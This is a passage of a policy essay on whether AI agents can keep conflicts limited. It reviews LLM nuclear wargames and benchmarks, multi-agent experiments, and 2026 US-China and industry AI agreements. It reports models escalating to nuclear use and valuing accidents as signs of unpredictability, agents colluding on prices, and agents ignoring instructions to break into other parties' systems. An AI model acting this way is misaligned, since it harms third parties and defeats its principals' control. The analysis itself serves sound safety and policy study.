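GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of limited nuclear use in one case out of six and lost all four games against other models. With one, it reached that level every time and won six games out of eight. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenario. In one of these scenarios, the models read that they faced destruction unless they struck first with nuclear weapons, which could have pushed a model to escalate even without a time limit.

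Models reached an all-out attack three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a side chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. In one game GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below all-out attack, and in the other it had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes, three steps below.

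A side that sets its limit just below catastrophe can cross that limit by accident. If it stayed at the final warning for five turns, with a 10 percent chance of an accident each turn, it would have a 41 percent chance of launching an all-out attack without choosing to. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. It could say so publicly, much as the United States admitted strafing a Soviet airfield in 1950. But the models sometimes reasoned that an accident was useful because it made them look dangerously unpredictable.

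No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, and they chose it only 45 times, or 6.9 percent of the time. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier for models to learn than giving in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

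The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation for part of this. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces also gained territory. Both sides lost troops as the fighting grew, but a model that held back while its opponent escalated would usually fall behind. The game was therefore closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma than to the stag hunt. In the Korean War, by contrast, American and Chinese leaders could expect to lose more from a wider war than they gained.

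### The same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for single decisions instead of playing out whole crises. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times.

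In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

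This looks very different from Payne's results, although both studies included GPT-5.2. In the benchmark, the models made one choice at a time, no scoring rule rewarded the more forceful option, and an opponent's earlier moves could not push them to escalate. The contrast suggests that the set-up accounts for much of the nuclear use in Payne's games, though the studies differ in too many ways to say how much.

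The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same prompt all agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which may have caused some of the variation, but the models showed only small preferences for particular positions in the list in the escalation scenarios.

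In otherwise identical situations, models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers on average) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser might take them into account. But a rival would have to know which country an agent was advising to predict how far it would escalate.

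### Did the models share a line?

Payne reports that all three models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct step, but took that step in most games. In *Shall we play a game?*, a shorter account for King's College London, Payne (2026) writes that the models saw a firebreak between battlefield use and attacks on cities, but none at first use.

The benchmark gives little support for a firebreak between tactical and strategic nuclear strikes. Some of its prompts mentioned a tactical strike as an option and others a strategic one, but only two of the eight models responded significantly differently to the two versions. This is a weak test, since the models were reacting to a suggestion and did not have to choose between the two kinds of strike. Still, the line in Payne's games lay above limited nuclear use, whereas the models in the benchmark mostly stopped at threats.

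A focal point also requires each side to expect the other to stop there. Claude Sonnet 4 often threatened all-out nuclear war but never started one, which Payne regards as a firm limit. But the limit applied only to Claude's own actions, and Gemini did not share it. Crossing a line also usually did not make the opponent retreat. After an action at the level of limited nuclear use or above, opponents de-escalated 18 percent of the time according to one passage in Payne's paper and 14 percent according to a table.

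The best candidate for a tacit limit in Payne's games comes from GPT-5.2 playing a copy of itself without a deadline. For 40 turns neither side went beyond nuclear signals, although one was slowly losing territory. But GPT-5.2 was also restrained in most games without a deadline against opponents that kept escalating. If it would have held back whatever the other side did, the two copies had no tacit agreement. American restraint in Korea, by contrast, depended partly on the enemy's conduct.

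Anthropic's clearest example of tacit coordination involved prices. Three to eight agents competed to sell goods bought at the same wholesale price, and each had instructions to maximize its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. A listed price is easy to recognize, and everyone can see when somebody undercuts it. Schelling's theory would predict that sellers who gain from high prices can settle on a high price without communicating.

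In another test, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Without a way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Perhaps no particular rate stood out as an obvious limit, and an agent that slowed down alone would only have lost its place. Agents can apparently keep a tacit limit if it is easy to recognize and they benefit from keeping it, but the price test is poor evidence that they would do so in a conflict.

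### Can anyone rely on a line that moves?

An opponent may hold back without being certain that the other side will too. In the original entry game, a better than even chance that the other would stay out was enough. An agent that keeps to a limit nine times out of ten easily meets that standard for a single decision.

An agent that usually respects a limit can still cross it eventually, because it makes many decisions. If it respects the limit 98 percent of the time and its decisions are independent, the chance that it has never crossed the limit falls below one half after 35 decisions and to about 36 percent after 50. Real decisions are not independent, because an agent can usually see what it did before. That could make it more consistent, or it could make further violations more likely after the first. The other side also cannot tell whether a violation happened by chance or reflects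 a change of policy.

A principal could use the inconsistency as a safeguard by asking the model five times and allowing a crossing only if all five answers recommend it. On the 24 percent of benchmark prompts with mixed answers, this would have blocked every nuclear option. The check would slow the agent down and would not stop a model that consistently gives a dangerous answer. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

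A model that behaves consistently in English may behave differently in another language. Touchent (2026) tested nine models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* Each model advised a country that was the only one with nuclear weapons and would win at once if it launched them, with no risk of retaliation. When the country was going to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. When the two countries were evenly matched, it launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese.

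The language of the model's reasoning seems to matter more than the language of the question. In a further test with the unnecessary strike and an English prompt, Touchent told Sonnet 4.6 to write out its analysis in either English or Japanese. The model launched the strike in 93 percent of runs with English reasoning and 37 percent with Japanese. Adding the instruction to analyse in English had raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent, so small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Five other models launched the strike in most runs whatever the language.

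These results are a particular problem for tacit limits, because focal points depend on what the two sides have in common. Two copies of the same model could still fail to settle on the same limit if their principals wrote their instructions differently or had them reason in different languages.

### What games between models can show

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, who designs wargames at Berkeley, call it a category error to treat such simulations as evidence about human crises. They argue that wargames exist to show how people reason under pressure, and that a game between models produces data only about models.

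That objection has less force here, because the question is how agents behave. Their explanation of the escalation is more important. Models learn from published writing on strategy, which covers threats and resolve at length but has little on how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie admit that nobody can be sure how models weigh this material. If they are right, however, a model's behaviour in a nuclear crisis may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a dispute over a server, where it would draw on different texts.

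It is also unclear whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been, because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave human players the same task. In an earlier study that both cite, Max Lamparth and others compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Large games with human players are possible. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran one with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) and found that fear of cyberattacks on their nuclear systems gave players no immediate reason to strike first.

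The results may also date quickly. Developers have replaced all three models Payne used. Touchent and Jensen and colleagues tested some later ones, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these are no longer the newest either. In Anthropic's experiment, earlier models usually ended in force or deadlock, while models released only months later usually reached a truce. Newer models might therefore do better in a nuclear crisis too, but nobody seems to have repeated Payne's games with them.

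### From cyberattacks to armed force

Fights between agents have so far taken place on computers, but the greater danger for governments is that one leads to armed force. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, reports a survey experiment on a related threshold. The survey asked Americans about hypothetical attacks on the United States that did similar damage by different means. They were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one, even when they considered the damage comparable.

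Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) list a survey as evidence in a debate about whether escalation depends on an attack's effects or its means. The survey's results support means. That fits Schelling's view that differences of kind make better limits than differences of degree, since it is easier to agree that an attack came through a computer than on how much harm it did.

If governments react as the survey's respondents did, a fight between their agents is less likely to start a war. But the respondents were members of the public, who don't have a government's responsibilities, and a cyberattack that killed many people might provoke a different reaction. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks* (2026) says there is still very little data on how cyber operations affect nuclear escalation.

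It is not known whether models observe the same threshold. Payne's list of actions runs from diplomatic protests and sanctions to troops and nuclear weapons, but neither it nor the benchmark's five options include a separate step for cyberattacks. A useful test would describe a cyberattack and a missile strike that do equal damage, and compare the responses models recommend to each.

### No outsiders

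None of these experiments measures how a conflict spreads, because none includes an outsider that is free to stay out. Payne's games had two players, and he leaves crises with more players to future work. The benchmark tested one state's decision and offered no option to consult allies. Anthropic's experiment had three agents, but their instructions brought all three into the conflict. The agents that gave up come closest to neutrals, but they had taken part in the conflict before withdrawing.

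Researchers could make a small change to Anthropic's set-up by adding a fourth agent, working on the same server at a task that did not conflict with the others. They could then vary whether the fight disrupted its work, whether one side asked it for help and whether it saw another bystander join in. If the fourth agent joined more often after seeing a bystander do so, that would be evidence that joining in spreads from one agent to the next. The Hugging Face investigation lacked such a comparison. The same test could show whether an instruction to stay neutral keeps an agent out once the fight disrupts its work.

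## Agreements among the governments and companies behind AI agents

AI agents may not keep their own fights small, but the governments and companies behind them could agree to limit those fights. In the autumn of 2026, the American and Chinese governments and several leading AI companies made promises that might help. These promises can be judged against the Concert of Europe. Its few members consulted each other before acting and gave up separate gains, and some were able and willing to resist a power that broke the rules.

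### The United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue in which the two countries would discuss AI's dangers and advantages, with the next exchange to take place "by November 2026". They also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

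On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

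It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a session of the Dialogue. The leaders met the deadline if their own conversation counts as the exchange, but if the fact sheet referred to a meeting of specialists, neither government seems to have announced one.

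Bessent claimed a larger result the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he gave a narrower limit, that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first limit is a difference of kind, which Schelling thought opponents could recognize, but governments could easily disagree about which actions are major. Both limits would be hard to check, because a missile strike looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also pointed out that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks.

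### The companies' promises

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its terms. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. It will monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
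2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside will check them too.
4. An independent committee of its board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards, and accepted that governments might later turn these steps into law. The accord is voluntary for now. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord establishes no common auditor or single method of testing, so two companies could pass their audits by different standards.

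The first promise bears directly on fights between agents, because agents that damage another company's systems will usually have broken into them. But under the four layers, the reports go to the company's own board, and the companies do not promise to warn the victim or one another, or to keep their agents out of other parties' fights.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a more demanding promise. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that AI companies embed outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

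Embedded evaluators could make breaches easier to see. METR's investigators began work at OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but an embedded evaluator might have noticed the message board while the agents were still using it. How much that helps other companies depends on whom the evaluator may tell, and how soon. An evaluator who can report only to the company's managers cannot warn a rival whose systems are under attack.

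### What is missing

| Part of the Concert | US–China Dialogue and channel | White House accord | Evaluator pledges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few members | Two governments | Six companies and the president | Two companies |
| Consultation before acting | Talks about risks, and alerts once an incident has occurred | Meetings about standards | Proposed as a separate step |
| Giving up separate gains | No | No | No |
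| Members able and willing to resist a breach | Able, but they have announced no response | No penalty | An evaluator could reveal a breach, but not punish it |

The groups are small enough to negotiate, and the American and Chinese leaders met three times between May and November. A fourth meeting was expected in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But each group leaves out principals whose agents could join a fight. No Chinese company signed the accord. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

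The incident channel comes closest to the Concert's habit of consulting, but it is for reporting AI incidents that have already happened. In 1831 the powers discussed how far French troops could go in Belgium and when they had to leave. A government that sends an alert through the channel doesn't have to consult the other government before retaliating, or before one of its own companies releases a model that could do more damage.

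Neither government has given up the advantages it hopes to gain from AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the new rule also limits renting these chips remotely. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Even if there are good reasons for these policies, a Chinese official who considers halting a company's agents during an incident has to wonder whether Americans will use the pause to get further ahead.

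The companies have the same difficulty. If each would gain by pressing on while the others slow down, they are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the entry game, and someone has to penalize any company that breaks the accord. Nvidia could refuse to sell chips to that company, but it has not promised to, and it would lose a large customer by doing so. An agreement between competitors to slow down or to boycott another company could also violate competition law.

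The United States and China could each punish a breach by cutting off supplies or attacking computers, but they have not said publicly what would count as one. The channel's subject is also uncertain. Trump's order of 29 September gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence", so he and Xi had agreed to report super intelligence incidents before the American government had defined the term.

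### A hypothetical fight between three companies

In an invented case, an American and a Chinese freight company both use AI agents to reserve space in a port through the same online system. The American company's agents cancel some Chinese reservations they believe are fraudulent. The Chinese company's agents treat this as sabotage and lock the American agents out. Soon each company's agents are deleting the other's records and stopping its programs. The Chinese company's agents then ask a Singaporean company's agents for passwords and computing power.

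The third company's agents could answer in seconds. Suppose the American company needs half an hour to notice the damage and another hour to report it, and officials need two hours to assess it and reach their counterparts in Beijing. The alert arrives after three and a half hours, too late to affect the answer. Whether the third company enters the fight therefore depends on what it did in advance. It could tell its agents to refuse such requests until a person approves. Giving them no passwords they could pass on would be safer, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack disregarded their instructions.

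The governments' channel would mainly help with a slower danger, that Beijing or Washington mistakes the fight for an attack by the other state. To prevent that, an alert would have to carry at least:

- the systems that the agents damaged, and when;
- the accounts the agents used, so that the other side can find them;
- who runs the agents, and whether anyone ordered the damage;
- what the sender has stopped so far, and what it wants the other side to stop.

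A government can make a more convincing case that nobody ordered the damage by announcing a time at which its side's agents will stop, because the other side can watch the activity end. A denial alone is weak, since a government that had ordered the damage would also deny it. Neither company will want to stop first, so the two governments might agree on one time for both. The next full hour would work because it stands out, as noon did to Schelling's travellers.

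VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several experts' views on what should trigger an alert, and those views would lead to different results in this case. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to systems in either country. The freight companies' case would meet that test within minutes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and a case involving two freight companies might never be that serious.

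A low threshold gives earlier warning but produces more alerts. If agents broke into systems in the other country 200 times a year and did serious harm twice, a channel that reported every break-in would carry 99 minor alerts for each serious one, and officials might stop reading them carefully. The governments could have technical staff exchange the minor reports and involve leaders only in the worst cases. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

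Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Without that rule, the American freight company might keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, and Washington would have nothing to send. He also thought the channel would last only if both governments could protect sensitive information. An alert has to describe the damage without showing the other government how to repeat it.

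Each freight company could halt its own agents. The American government could ask its company to stop, but the accord gives it no power to order this, and the freight company never signed the accord. Beijing could probably get a Chinese company to comply sooner. Neither government could give orders to the company in Singapore, whose government is not part of the channel. Only the operator of the reservation system could stop both sides at once, by suspending every account, so the governments would need a way to reach the operator as well as each other. Suspending every account would also interrupt the port's business, much as an automatic halt of all agents would.

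### Can a few leading powers restrain themselves?

Supporters of a small group point out that few companies can build the most capable models, and that most of these companies are American or Chinese. A small group can agree more quickly than a large conference. Haass and Kupchan made a similar case for a general concert in 2021, and Amodei's second and third steps apply much the same idea to AI. The companies and the American and Chinese governments have at least one interest in common, since none of them wants agents that nobody can control.

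Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He told a panel, according to VOA, that September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. He still thought talks could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. Slantchev's account of the Concert supports McGuire's caution. The settlement of 1815 had satisfied the two strongest powers before they began to cooperate, whereas every new model can change the balance between the United States and China.

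*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain decisive superiority through AI, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter each power from making a bid for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and says that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

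The threat of sabotage would supply the penalty that the agreements of 2026 lack. For the threat to work, though, a government must detect a rival's project in time, be able to stop it, and prefer the risk of war to the risk of falling behind. A rival that doubts any of this may go ahead with its project. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognize that sabotage could escalate. They want governments to make clear which projects would provoke sabotage, and to build data centres far from cities so that attacks on them would kill fewer people.

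When governments expect sabotage, clashes that nobody ordered also become more dangerous. If American agents accidentally damaged a Chinese AI company's computers, Beijing would have reason to suspect that a deliberate campaign had begun. Governments that rely on threats of sabotage would therefore need a working channel for discussing incidents even more than governments that trust each other. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, seems to doubt that the present course is safe. On 22 November he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence, and urged researchers to depart from the "default path".

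### The complaint of those left out

Trump and Xi also held a summit with Vladimir Putin on the day they met in Shenzhen. An informal meeting of three great powers looks much like a concert, but the four points in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) do not mention AI or any current war. The leaders agreed that the International Criminal Court, which seeks Putin's arrest, must not abuse its jurisdiction. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, wrote that nearly every commitment protected the three from accountability, promised more fuel or repeated an old vow.

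Smaller AI companies have a similar grievance. Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that they were unhappy about rules the government would not publish. Standards that six large companies write could also keep competitors out, because large companies can more easily pay for auditors and internal teams.

One reply is that only powerful countries can restrain each other, since a treaty among a hundred countries without advanced AI would not stop an American or Chinese agent. Leaving binding decisions to the United Nations, as Haass and Kupchan suggested, would answer part of the complaint, but this may be hard to arrange for AI because Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it. Meanwhile, China has looked for partners outside the small group. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mostly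 in the Global South. These partnerships give those countries some choice, but could also leave them following one of two sets of rules.

The strongest evidence for the complaint comes from Australia, which said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia is not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing. The two governments could partly fix this by promising to alert any country whose systems an agent enters. They would have to admit more of their companies' failures, but without sharing the technology they are competing over.
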